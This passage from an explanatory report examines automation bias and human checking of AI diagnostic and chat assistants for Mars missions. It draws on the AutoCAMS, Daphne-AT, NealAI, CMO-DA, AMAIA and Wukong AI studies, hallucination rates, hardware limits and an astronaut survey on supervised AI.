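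The 10% miss rate is also optimistic. The AutoCAMS aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses, or about 5%, and the students missed that error 43% of the time, even though most of them opened nearly all the readings they needed. At that miss rate, if an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, 2.1% of its diagnoses would be errors that nobody catches.

A crew could do better by choosing which answers to check. If it checks a fifth of them, and that fifth contains half of the errors, the share of answers with uncaught errors falls from 4.1% to 2.75%. Software could help by marking its uncertain answers. This works only if the marked answers are more likely to be wrong, and the crew would still not check a wrong answer that was left unmarked.

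Adding a second checker helps if the two people make different mistakes. Two independent checkers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, so 0.05% of answers would be uncaught errors. If both look at the same misleading display, the second may add almost nothing. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there. Houston could be a more independent second checker for a Mars crew. Despite the signal delay, it could catch a bad maintenance plan in time, but not a bad command to a pump.

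### What might keep a crew checking

Many of the Berlin students followed the aid despite an explicit warning that it could be wrong. Seeing the aid fail worked better than the warning. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it was wrong at the end, only 2 of those 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 (20%) who had not seen it fail before.

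The early failure affected how much students checked for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses. But they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the last failure.

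A Mars crew could get this experience in training, using simulator software that sometimes gives wrong diagnoses, and could repeat the exercise during the flight. Nobody knows how often they would need to repeat it, because the longest sessions in the experiment included only two hours of work. The students also had to learn that the aid could fail. Astronauts would already know that, but over several quiet months they might lose the habit of acting on it.

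Putting false diagnoses into the real ship's software would be riskier. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A crew might also mistake a real fault for an exercise. A separate simulator aboard would avoid these risks and also let the crew practise manual control. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. The AutoCAMS results support some hands-on work, since students who carried out the responses themselves kept improving at them.

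Simulators cannot show a crew every fault, because engineers can only simulate the faults they know about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving instead of a fixed response to each fault. She thought the most successful automation might require the most training, because its operators would so rarely have to step in. Mars mission planners, however, hope that software will reduce how much a crew of four has to learn.

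Engineers can also automate some of the checking. After the grounding, the NTSB recommended that ships' navigation systems compare positions from several independent receivers and warn the crew when they disagree. It also wanted important alarms to continue until somebody turns them off. On the Royal Majesty, an automatic comparison of the GPS and Loran-C positions might have prevented the accident without requiring anyone to stay alert for 34 hours.

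This works well for position, because two instruments can measure the same thing in different ways. No second instrument can measure a diagnosis, but software could show the astronaut which reading is most likely to prove the diagnosis wrong and ask them to enter its value before they see the diagnosis. That would make it harder to look at the reading without taking it in, though none of these experiments tested the idea. Explanations might also help if they draw attention to evidence both for and against the software's answer.

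Any such measure can become another routine. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea, arguing that the usual remedies for human error, including training, procedures and further automation, can make a problem worse. The captain of the Royal Majesty had introduced one such remedy by requiring his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but every plot made the false position look more certain.

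A long voyage would test these measures in conditions that the experiments did not cover. The Berlin students were paid volunteers who faced a new fault every few minutes. A Mars crew might go for weeks without a serious one, seeing the same screens and the same people every day. The crew would have plenty of reasons to keep checking software that was often wrong, but it would be harder to keep them checking software that made no serious mistake until the seventh month.

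## The Daphne-AT assistant in the laboratory and in simulated missions

The students in the Berlin experiments used a diagnostic aid for a few hours and had no experience running a spacecraft. Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested a similar assistant, Daphne-AT, with people more like a real crew. It clearly helped graduate students find and fix life-support faults, but when trained professionals used it during 45-day simulated missions, it had no significant effect on how quickly they resolved faults.

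### How Daphne-AT works

"AT" stands for anomaly treatment. Daniel Selva, an aerospace engineer at Texas A&M, leads the project, which began in 2018 with a team that includes the former astronaut Bonnie Dunbar. NASA's Human Research Program pays for it.

Daphne-AT monitors live readings of oxygen, carbon dioxide, contaminants and other conditions in the cabin, and alerts the crew when a reading leaves its normal range. It then looks for a known fault that would produce the same pattern of abnormal readings, which engineers call the fault's signature. For example, carbon dioxide that rises while oxygen falls might point to a failure in the machine that removes carbon dioxide. Daphne-AT lists the likely causes and recommends a procedure, which an astronaut carries out.

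Daphne-AT gets its knowledge of faults from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, describes a graph of several hundred items and links, taken largely from procedures NASA had used in earlier simulated missions. The graph connects each piece of equipment to the faults it can have, and each fault to the procedure for fixing it.

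The crew can also ask questions in ordinary words, such as what a normal oxygen level is. The first versions worked only with the kinds of question that programmers had prepared. Selva told the podcast This Week in Space (2025) that a language model now handles these questions. Most answers still come from the knowledge graph, which helps prevent made-up answers.

Selva describes Daphne-AT as a way to study how people work with an assistant rather than an attempt to build the most advanced AI. Like the fault model in the water-analyser experiment, Daphne-AT can match readings only to faults that somebody has listed.

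### Twelve students and ten faults

In the first laboratory study, 12 people, whose average age was about 25, each completed two sessions, one with Daphne-AT and one without. In each session, they had to resolve five life-support faults under time pressure. Texas A&M Engineering says the participants were all graduate students, with varying levels of aerospace engineering knowledge and flight experience.

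The faults came from a NASA program that simulates life-support equipment. To make the repairs, the students moved around a virtual copy of HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, and followed the same procedures that HERA crews use. HERA is a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston where volunteers live through simulated missions. *3D Interactive Model of HERA to Support ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* (Woodruff, Beebe and colleagues, 2021) describes the virtual copy.

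The researchers counted how many faults each student resolved and how long it took. Afterwards the students filled in questionnaires about their workload, situation awareness and trust in the software. The averages below come from *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues. The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people) to put the three measures on one scale. This calculation assumes that all the margins in the abstract are standard errors.

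| Measure | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 66.0 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Situation awareness, as rated by the students | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The first two differences are large. If Daphne-AT made no difference, results at least this far apart would turn up by chance about twice in a thousand experiments (*p* = 0.002 for each). The students also took less time with the assistant.

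The result for situation awareness was weaker. Its *p*-value was 0.052, just over the usual limit of 0.05, so the team reports no significant change in the total. Two of its three parts did improve. The questionnaire, known as SART, combines the parts as

situation awareness = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

where *U* is how well people feel they understand the situation, *D* is how much attention it demands, and *S* is how much attention they have to give it. With Daphne-AT, the students reported better understanding and less demand on their attention. Both changes raise the total. The third part may have fallen, because people can pay less attention to an easier task, or 12 students may simply have been too few to establish a change in the total.

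SART also records how well people think they understand a situation, and they can be wrong. The AutoCAMS students, for example, misremembered readings they had just opened, which a questionnaire like SART might not have revealed.

Without Daphne-AT, the students used a manual of about ten pages that explained the equipment, its usual faults and how to fix them. They had about two hours to get used to everything. Some of Daphne-AT's benefit may therefore have come from helping them find the right information faster. That would still be useful in an emergency, but it is much easier for software than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

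### Professionals in a simulated spacecraft

HERA houses crews of four for 45 days. The volunteers in these tests included engineers, pilots and nurses. They also took part in many other studies during their stay, some of which involved losing sleep.

Selva and colleagues describe a test in two phases. First, each person worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. Then all four worked together on six faults that were more complicated, using the assistant for three. Most faults affected life-support equipment, such as the machines that remove carbon dioxide or filter out contaminants, though some were in the power supply and set off alarms across several systems. The researchers also created harder cases in which one failure led to another or two happened together.

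The first mission ran from October to December 2021. Soon afterwards, the team reported that all its results, from both HERA and the laboratory, showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. But with all the crews included, Texas A&M Engineering reports no significant effect on the time needed to resolve faults. Selva told This Week in Space that the large benefit seen in the laboratory did not appear in HERA.

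Reports differ on how many crews tested Daphne-AT in HERA. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, counts four missions and 16 people, which matches HERA's Campaign 6, the series that began with the 2021 mission. Texas A&M Engineering counts eight crews of four, or 32 people. The larger number probably includes four crews from a second campaign, because Selva mentions two separate studies in HERA. The most likely candidate is Campaign 7, which also used 45-day missions, according to Oxford (2024) in *Crew completes simulated Mars Mission at JSC*. The team was developing a more advanced Daphne-AT by then, so the later crews may have used a different version.

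| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 graduate students | Professionals, in crews of four |
| Period of the study | About two hours | 45 days |
| Help available without Daphne-AT | Ten-page manual | One-page emergency chart |
| Faults per person working alone | Five with, five without | Three with, three without |
| Effect on time | Faster with Daphne-AT | No significant effect |

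There is little evidence that a lack of trust explains the difference. On the same questionnaire, the average score was 30.7 for the students in the laboratory, 26.0 for the professional HERA crew members working alone and 30.6 for the same crew members working in groups. The students scored nearly 5 points higher than crew members working alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Selva also says the team did not find significantly higher trust in the laboratory.

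Selva recalls two commercial pilots who were more reluctant to use the assistant. At least one of the reluctant participants was also the mission's commander, who felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to stay in control. A real crew would include people like this, and the Royal Majesty case makes it hard to call their caution a fault, though it could cancel some of the time the software saves.

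### Why the benefit disappeared

Selva thinks the emergency chart may be the main reason. The chart is a large one-page table, based on those used for the space station. It lists each fault's signature next to its cause and the procedure for fixing it. For a familiar fault, an astronaut may find the answer faster on the chart than on a computer.

Daphne-AT added little for the professional crew because its knowledge graph came largely from HERA's own procedures, and the crew's chart already arranged much the same information for quick use. The students had to find that information in a manual, so the assistant saved them a step.

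Training probably mattered too. Selva points out that the researchers can present only a limited number of faults, and the professionals had weeks to learn them. Someone who has already seen a carbon dioxide scrubber fail can recognise the next failure without software.

This also limits how much time any assistant can save. Suppose a student needs 8 minutes to find the cause of a fault and 10 minutes to repair it. An assistant that halves the diagnosis time cuts the total from 18 minutes to 14, or by 22%. With the same assistant, a trained astronaut who finds the cause in 2 minutes would go from 12 minutes to 11, a saving of only 8%. The number of faults resolved is limited in a similar way, because a crew that already solves nearly all of them cannot improve much.

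The HERA crews also had a less convenient assistant. Dutta, Josan and colleagues report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. It also confused words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". Early tests showed that people needed to wake the assistant with a spoken word and talk to it while their hands were busy with equipment. The team dropped the conversational interface for Campaign 6, so those crews had to use the assistant through its screens.

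### What a null result can hide

A result that is not statistically significant leaves open how large the effect might be. In Campaign 6, 16 people each worked alone in both conditions. If Daphne-AT had helped them by 1.1 standard deviations, the size of its effect on the number of faults the students resolved, a standard test would have detected the benefit more than 95% of the time. The test would have missed a benefit half that size nearly half the time. Each person also faced only three faults in each condition, so one unusually hard fault could distort an average.

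The group sessions were an even weaker test of speed, because four people working on one fault produce only one time measurement, so even eight crews give only eight comparisons.

Karasinski and colleagues' test of scheduling aids had similar trouble in the same campaign, though it compared two groups of people, which is less sensitive than comparing each person with themselves. A small sample could therefore hide a modest benefit from Daphne-AT, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as the students had.

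The HERA habitat has few simulated faults, so its chart also has the advantage of fitting on a page, which a real ship could not reproduce. The space station has thousands of procedures, so finding the right one is harder, and a trained astronaut might need software for it even if a chart is enough in HERA.

The null result still matters because astronauts are much more like the HERA volunteers than like students with two hours' practice. They train for years and carry well-designed emergency procedures. If NASA relied on the laboratory study alone, it would probably overestimate how much an assistant helps with common faults. It might even buy a complicated program when a good chart would be enough, and a paper chart also works when the computers are down.

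But astronauts can also be novices, because seven months into a voyage a crew might face a fault that its training never covered or that it last practised a year earlier. Selva suspects that assistants will be most useful with complicated or unknown faults like these. The HERA experiments did not settle this, because they simulated faults that the researchers understood, and the baseline Daphne-AT had no good way to handle a fault missing from its knowledge graph.

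Letting the crew supply information may be part of the answer. The baseline version waited for questions and could not use information from the crew. Dutta and colleagues describe a planned version that would work more like a colleague in mission control. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a broken sensor, it would ask an astronaut to look at the filter and then revise its diagnosis. In the ammonia scenario from Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the software also asks the crew for evidence. This could give trained people a reason to use the assistant rather than a chart, and the astronaut would have seen part of the evidence directly.

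### Explanations and wrong recommendations

Neither of the comparisons above can show what happens when Daphne-AT is wrong because, according to Selva, it nearly always gave the right answer. That made it easy to trust, and more than 70% of the students in the first study considered it reliable and trustworthy, which was a fair judgement of the software they had used.

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed faults in two sessions, and the assistant explained its recommendations in only one of them.

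When the assistant gave explanations, people diagnosed more successfully and had higher trust, situation awareness and confidence. The assistant's accuracy had a significant effect on performance, workload and confidence, but not on trust.

This result is worrying for a Mars crew, because an astronaut should rely less on software that is often wrong. But it is another null result, from only 30 people split into three groups. Selva told This Week in Space that in later studies, where Daphne's accuracy varied, trust rose and fell depending on whether Daphne had just been right. Both findings could be true if people react to each success or failure but end up with similar trust overall.

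The benefit of explanations is also an average over good and bad recommendations. An explanation can help someone see that a diagnosis does not fit the readings, or it can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. If explanations raise confidence in good and bad recommendations alike, the better average could hide some serious mistakes. This misplaced trust would be a form of automation bias, and more explanation would make it worse.

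Medical experiments have found this kind of harm. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI assistant. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. Explanations that combined words with a map of the relevant parts of the image were the most useful, perhaps because a doctor could check the words against the image. Explanations did harm when their quality did not match that of the AI's answer, as when a correct diagnosis came with a mostly wrong explanation.

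A later medical study also suggests that expertise matters. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation. People also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Reading medical images is a different task from repairing a scrubber, but these findings are a reason not to assume that the explanations in the Daphne experiment would help a trained crew as much.

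Software can also report its uncertainty. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared two ways of doing this. The basic explanation described in words how likely each cause was, while the advanced one gave a number and a detailed justification. Every participant used both, on some faults where Daphne's diagnosis was fairly certain and others where it was not.

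People performed significantly worse when the assistant was uncertain, but the advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. Suppose Daphne rates a clogged filter at 55% and a broken sensor at 45%. An astronaut who sees those numbers has a good reason to inspect the filter before replacing anything, while "likely" and "possible" could describe a wide range of odds. The numbers help only if they are accurate. If the real cause is missing from the knowledge graph, the software could give a listed fault 90%, and the detailed justification would make that wrong diagnosis harder to doubt.

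HospiMedica reports that one possible remedy is to have people commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's. On a Mars ship, one astronaut could work from the emergency chart while another consulted the assistant, and they could compare answers before touching the equipment. If the answers differed, they would look again. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right if engineers had written the chart and the knowledge graph from the same procedures, because a mistake in a procedure would appear in both.

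## Language-model assistants for astronauts

Daphne-AT uses a language model mainly to interpret the crew's questions and takes most of its answers from a database of known faults. In several newer assistants, the language model writes the answer itself. Crews on the International Space Station and on China's Tiangong station each tried one in the summer of 2025, and teams in the United States and France are testing others on the ground. Developers have published much more about what these assistants can do than about how often they are wrong. The main exception is NealAI, from the German Aerospace Center.

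CIMON, a floating, talking robot about the size of a medicine ball, reached the International Space Station in 2018 with IBM's Watson software. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it relied on pre-programmed responses and on IBM's computers on the ground. On a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth, an assistant that depended on ground computers would take 40 minutes to reply. A second version of CIMON followed in 2019, partly to study whether an assistant could reduce stress. MIT Technology Review's *An emotionally intelligent AI could support astronauts on a trip to Mars* called the early results mixed.

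### NealAI and the four robots

In July 2025, an astronaut on the space station controlled four robots in a mock Martian landscape in Wessling, Germany: a humanoid called Justin, two four-legged robots and a rover. In *NealAI*, Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues describe the chat assistant they built to answer the astronaut's questions about the robots, the control screen and the day's goals. NealAI could not send commands. The astronaut typed from orbit, but the language model ran on the ground beside the robots, so the test did not show that a spacecraft's computers could run it.

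A language model's training would not cover today's mission plan or where a robot is standing. NealAI therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant information and gives it to the model along with the question. It works in three steps:

1. The language model sorts the question into one of five types: a robot's actions, steering a robot by hand, the control screen, the mission plan, or general.
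2. The software fetches information for that type. For the screen or the plan, this is a fixed text. For an action, the software checks whether the robot can do it now. If Justin can't, a conventional planning program works out what has to happen first.
3. The language model writes an answer from this information, and a further check blocks answers that have nothing to do with the mission.

When the astronaut asked how to pick up a sample container, NealAI replied that the robot first had to locate the handover station and go there, and that the command should then become available. A wrong answer here would mostly waste time, because the control software blocks a command until the robot is ready for it, but a wrong answer about which valve to close on a Mars ship could do much more harm.

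### How often NealAI was right

The team later tested NealAI on 387 questions, using simulated copies of the robots. One of the developers judged the answers without knowing which information the software had fetched. An answer counted as correct if it contained the relevant facts and nothing invented, and 76% passed.

About 86% of answers were correct when NealAI had chosen the right source, compared with 43% when it had chosen the wrong one. These figures make it possible to estimate how often it chose correctly. If *q* is the share of questions for which it chose the right source, then

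0.86*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*) = 0.76

which gives *q* = 0.77. NealAI therefore went to the wrong source for nearly a quarter of the questions, and those questions produced a little over half of its wrong answers. Perfect retrieval would have raised its score only to about 86%, because the model also made mistakes when it had the right information.

When NealAI chose the wrong source for questions about the control screen, only 5% of its answers were correct, because nothing else it had been given described the screen. Choosing the wrong source reduced accuracy less for questions about robot actions, because the model always received a list of what the robot could do at that moment.

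That list also caused problems in the first step, where the team had included it with a description of the robot to help the model sort the questions. They then repeated the sorting test without this information.

| Type of question | Right source, with robot information | Right source, without it |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82% | 93% |
| Steering a robot by hand | 71% | 90% |
| Mission plan | 89% | 97% |
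| Control screen | 74% | 92% |
| Robot actions | 74% | 48% |

Giving the model information about the robots improved its answers to questions about actions but worsened its answers to every other type of question. Knestel and colleagues think the names of the actions led the model to mistake, for example, a question about steering for one about an action. A larger model might do better, and they plan to test this. Deciding how much information to give the model would be harder on a ship with thousands of procedures than it was with four robots.

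The astronaut began with five prepared questions, which NealAI had the information to answer, and then spent a few minutes asking whatever came to mind. NealAI correctly named the two robots that resemble dogs. It then wrongly described Bert, the smaller of the two, as the fastest of the four robots. The astronaut asked how fast that was, but NealAI had no memory of the conversation, so it rejected the question as off-topic. The developers had turned memory off because longer inputs made the answers worse. When the astronaut asked directly for Bert's speed, NealAI correctly answered that it did not have this information, so it had no basis for calling Bert the fastest.

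The astronaut rated NealAI 5 out of 6 for general information, 4 for the robots and the screen, and 3 for its knowledge of the mission. These ratings are one person's opinion after a short session, but they roughly match the test results.

### Three ways to get a wrong answer

A retrieval system can find the wrong document. Many assistants split manuals into passages, turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same with the question. The language model then receives the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. But the instructions for a ship's main carbon dioxide scrubber and its backup might use almost the same words, so their numbers would be similar. An astronaut could receive a clear and accurate summary of the procedure for the wrong scrubber.

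The information can also be out of date. NealAI checked the robots' condition each time someone asked a question, but this works only if the data are current. In the false ammonia alarm of 2015, the data unit failed two seconds after the alarm. An assistant that looked up the last stored reading would have reported the accumulator at 55.62%. Unless it also gave the time of the reading, the crew might have thought this was the current level. Manuals can become outdated too, because a ship may no longer match its diagrams after seven months of repairs.

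The third kind of error is invention, which engineers call hallucination. When the astronaut asked NealAI how to realign the overlays on the control screen, NealAI put the question in the wrong category. The model therefore never received the description of the screen, and it made up an answer. A language model can write a plausible paragraph even without the relevant information, whereas a search engine that finds nothing usually returns nothing.

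An assistant can reduce the first two errors by showing the passage it used and the time of each reading. An astronaut could then see that the passage was about the backup scrubber. The astronaut could also catch an invented answer by opening the passage and finding that it does not support the answer. But reading the passage is one more check that a busy crew could stop doing properly, as the people in the Berlin experiments did.

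### A medical assistant from NASA and Google

A Mars crew may not include a doctor. The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA) is a prototype that asks about symptoms, guides an examination, suggests a diagnosis and recommends treatment. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, writes in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* that it is meant to support a crew medical officer or flight surgeon.

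Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*, tested the assistant, CMO-DA, with a kind of exam that medical schools use. Examiners watch a candidate deal with a simulated patient and mark each part of the work. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, marked CMO-DA on three cases. It scored 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain.

News reports often misdescribe these scores. Jacobs's *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy* calls them "diagnostic accuracy", but 74% is the share of marks CMO-DA earned on one simulated patient. It does not mean that CMO-DA would correctly diagnose 74 out of 100 people with flank pain, and three cases are too few to estimate that figure.

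Nelson and colleagues' abstract also reports that CMO-DA did better on diagnosis than on treatment, a difference the marks don't show, and that it sometimes had trouble with complex cases that depended on context. The weaker results on treatment matter because a crew may be able to reconsider a diagnosis but cannot take back a drug it has already given.

NASA later added an ultrasound probe. Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes a demonstration in Houston in which CMO-DA guided a person playing the medical officer through a case of flank pain, including a scan for kidney stones. Ejenta, which supplied the software that connects the medical devices, adds that nobody uses CMO-DA for operational decisions and that NASA is not developing software for flight. Red Hat, whose software runs the models, however,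 describes the current tests as preparation for a move to the space station. The tests run without a cloud connection on a copy of a computer already aboard the station. In May 2026, Le, in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*, still called CMO-DA a proof of concept.

### The robot that fetches the bag

In October 2026, Google announced that it was working with NASA on a robot to go with CMO-DA. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions* gives the example of an astronaut with severe back pain. The robot would fetch the ultrasound equipment and help position it, and the medical officer would study the images and decide what to do. The rest of the time, the robot would move cargo, organise tools and help with maintenance.

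In the first laboratory trials, the robot found and moved a medical bag 85% of the time. Google has not confirmed a complete, space-ready robot. TechRadar points out that fetching a bag is a basic task and that the result does not show whether the robot could help with a medical examination.

Whether an 85% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. If the robot can try again after missing the bag, it would succeed within two tries about 98% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. If a job has three steps that each work 85% of the time and allow no second try, the robot would finish only 61% of jobs. Failing to fetch a bag is a nuisance, but pressing an ultrasound probe too hard against a patient could injure them.

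Google and NASA are developing a robot that could accompany astronauts to Mars. Engineers train its models on Google's cloud computers, and the models can then run on small, low-power devices nearby, according to Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot que podría acompañar a los astronautas en sus viajes a Marte* (2026). Google's newest general robot model, by contrast, runs on cloud servers. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that robots using this newer model assembled car parts with a 96% success rate. A Mars ship could not use it unless Google made a version that ran aboard.

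### AMAIA, which can also operate equipment

The French space agency, CNES, has given its assistant, AMAIA, a wider role. According to *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025), AMAIA answers questions, operates lights, pumps and fans in a simulated habitat, and can drive a prototype rover. It runs entirely without an internet connection.

AMAIA uses a small program to recognise common commands, such as turning on the greenhouse light, and carry them out in about 0.2 seconds. Any request the program does not recognise goes to a language model, which picks a tool, checks the result and uses another tool if needed. Looking up a procedure this way takes 6 to 8 seconds, and a request with several steps takes 8 to 12.

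When an astronaut tells AMAIA to switch off a pump, the main danger is that AMAIA misunderstands the command or that the astronaut has forgotten what else depends on the pump. The fast program can carry out commands such as "Turn off the water pump" in 0.2 seconds, which is too quick for anyone to change their mind. In the 2013 cooling failure, controllers mistakenly believed it was safe to stop the water to the Columbus heat exchanger, and an assistant that obeyed at once would have let them do it sooner.

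AMAIA can also schedule a command for later, such as turning off a fan in 20 minutes. By then the cabin may have changed. For example, a crewmate could have started working in the area the fan ventilates, where stale air would collect in weightlessness once the fan stopped. Before acting, the software would need to check the cabin again or ask the crew.

Six volunteers used AMAIA's text chat for a month at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah, where they had contact with mission support for perhaps an hour a day. They praised the chat for being clear, responsive and easy to use. The team also found problems with speech recognition. Baron and colleagues mostly measured speed, and say they still have to measure how often AMAIA understands a request, answers correctly and completes a task.

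### Wukong AI on Tiangong

China's space station received its first large AI model, Wukong AI, in July 2025. According to China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong*, the assistant came from a Chinese research laboratory and the country's astronaut training centre, and a cargo ship delivered special computing hardware for it.

The day before a spacewalk in August, two astronauts asked Wukong AI for the work schedule, and it replied with links and guidance. One of the astronauts, Wang Jie, called the content "highly comprehensive" (China Daily, 2025). After a month, the training centre said the assistant was running stably and the crew's feedback was positive.

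Looking up a schedule is a modest task and a good early test, because the crew can check the answer with mission control. Business Standard's *China's space station taikonauts now have an AI assistant* lists more ambitious uses, including handling faults and giving psychological support. Favourable comments from the crew and the developers are weak evidence that Wukong AI could do these jobs well.

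Wukong AI combines a model aboard the station with another on the ground, which does the deeper analysis. A Mars crew could use the same arrangement. The onboard model would give a first answer, and a larger model on Earth would send a better one after a round-trip delay of up to about 44 minutes. The crew would have only the first answer when dealing with an urgent fault, and during a communications blackout the crew might wait three weeks for the second.

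### Why the models aboard are small

A language model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, and a computer has to hold all of them in memory to run it quickly. The memory required, in gigabytes (GB), is roughly

memory = *N* × *b* / 8

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions and *b* is the number of bits used to store each one. Engineers can compress a model by using fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows the requirement for models of several sizes, including those that these projects used.

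| Parameters | Example | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Smallest model listed for CMO-DA | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 24 billion | NealAI and AMAIA | 48 GB | 12 GB |
| 405 billion | Largest model listed for CMO-DA | 810 GB | about 200 GB |
| 1 trillion | Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025 | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

NealAI and AMAIA used compressed versions of a model from the French company Mistral, running on powerful graphics cards. NealAI took an average of 4.5 seconds to produce a response.

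Even with enough memory, a slower computer would take a long time to answer. For each word or part of a word that a model like Mistral's writes, the computer has to read nearly all the model's parameters. A fast graphics card can read about 1,000 GB a second, so it could read a 12 GB model about 80 times a second. A computer that read 24 GB a second could do so only twice a second, and a 200-word answer would take about two minutes.

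Spacecraft computers also have to survive radiation, which can change stored data or damage chips, and the most resistant chips tend to be much slower than the best ones on Earth. Power is also limited. The graphics card in AMAIA's computer can draw about 450 watts, all of which the ship's cooling system would have to remove as heat. In the 2013 failure, controllers switched off equipment because they could not cool it. A Mars crew with the same problem might have to shut down its assistant while the crew needed help diagnosing the failure, unless the designers had classed the assistant as essential equipment.

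Small models will improve before anyone leaves for Mars, and a ship could carry better hardware than today's. But engineers choose a ship's computers years before launch, and the crew needs time to train with the software. One person in Anderson's survey wanted the AI frozen before flight, so that the version aboard would behave exactly like the one tested on the ground. By the end of a two-and-a-half-year mission, a frozen model would be well behind the best on Earth.

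### Stronger models also guess

The strongest models of late 2026 run in large data centres and can solve far harder technical problems than the small models in these assistants. But they still give wrong answers when they do not know the facts, some much more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses, instead of admitting that it does not know, on questions it fails to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

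A model that can answer more questions can be less safe to rely on if it guesses at the rest. Suppose one model can answer 950 out of 1,000 questions about a ship and guesses wrongly on 59% of the others, giving about 30 wrong answers. A second model can answer only 900 but guesses wrongly on 4% of the others, so it gives 4 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 96 times. An astronaut who has a manual to hand, or time to ask Houston, might well prefer the second.

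These rates come from general knowledge questions, so they can't be compared directly with NealAI's 76%. Retrieval should reduce guessing by supplying the facts. But within a few minutes NealAI both reported having no answer and produced a fabricated one, so the crew could not have relied on a confident answer to mean that the system had found the right document.

### Answering, recommending and commanding

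The evidence for these assistants gets thinner as their duties become more consequential.

| Duty | System | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | NealAI | Astronaut | 76% of 387 test answers correct; one astronaut's ratings |
| Answering | Wukong AI | Astronauts | Comments from the crew and developers |
| Recommending | CMO-DA | Crew medical officer | Exam marks in three simulated cases; a demonstration |
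| Carrying out commands | AMAIA | Person giving the command | Response times; comments from six volunteers |
| Handling equipment | NASA and Google's robot | Astronaut directing it | 85% success at moving a bag |

Unlike the Daphne-AT studies, these tests did not compare crews with and without an assistant. They therefore cannot show whether an assistant would make a mission safer, or how often a crew would act on its mistakes.

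The duties are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. An astronaut who asks which procedure to use for a failed pump will probably carry out whichever one the assistant names. If nobody checks the choice, the answer has much the same effect as a command. Automation bias could therefore give an assistant more influence over the ship than its designers intended, even if it cannot control any equipment directly.

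### What crew members and developers want

Anderson asked astronauts how much they would let AI do. The survey went to 123 people in Houston, 73 of them in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Only 27 started it and 25 finished. Seventeen of those who started were analog astronauts and 8 had flown in space. The other 2 were presumably astronauts who had not yet flown.

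The survey described four situations, from routine checks to a hole in the hull that was leaking air. Respondents mostly wanted AI to work as a supervised assistant, and nobody preferred a fully autonomous AI. Nearly all wanted a person to be able to override it at any time. They also set higher standards for more dangerous situations. In one situation, 92% wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99% of the time, far above NealAI's 76%.

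The survey had so few answers that its results are only a rough guide. Anderson gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which does not account for the possibility that people with strong opinions were more likely to reply. The survey also measured what people wanted, which may differ from what would keep them safe.

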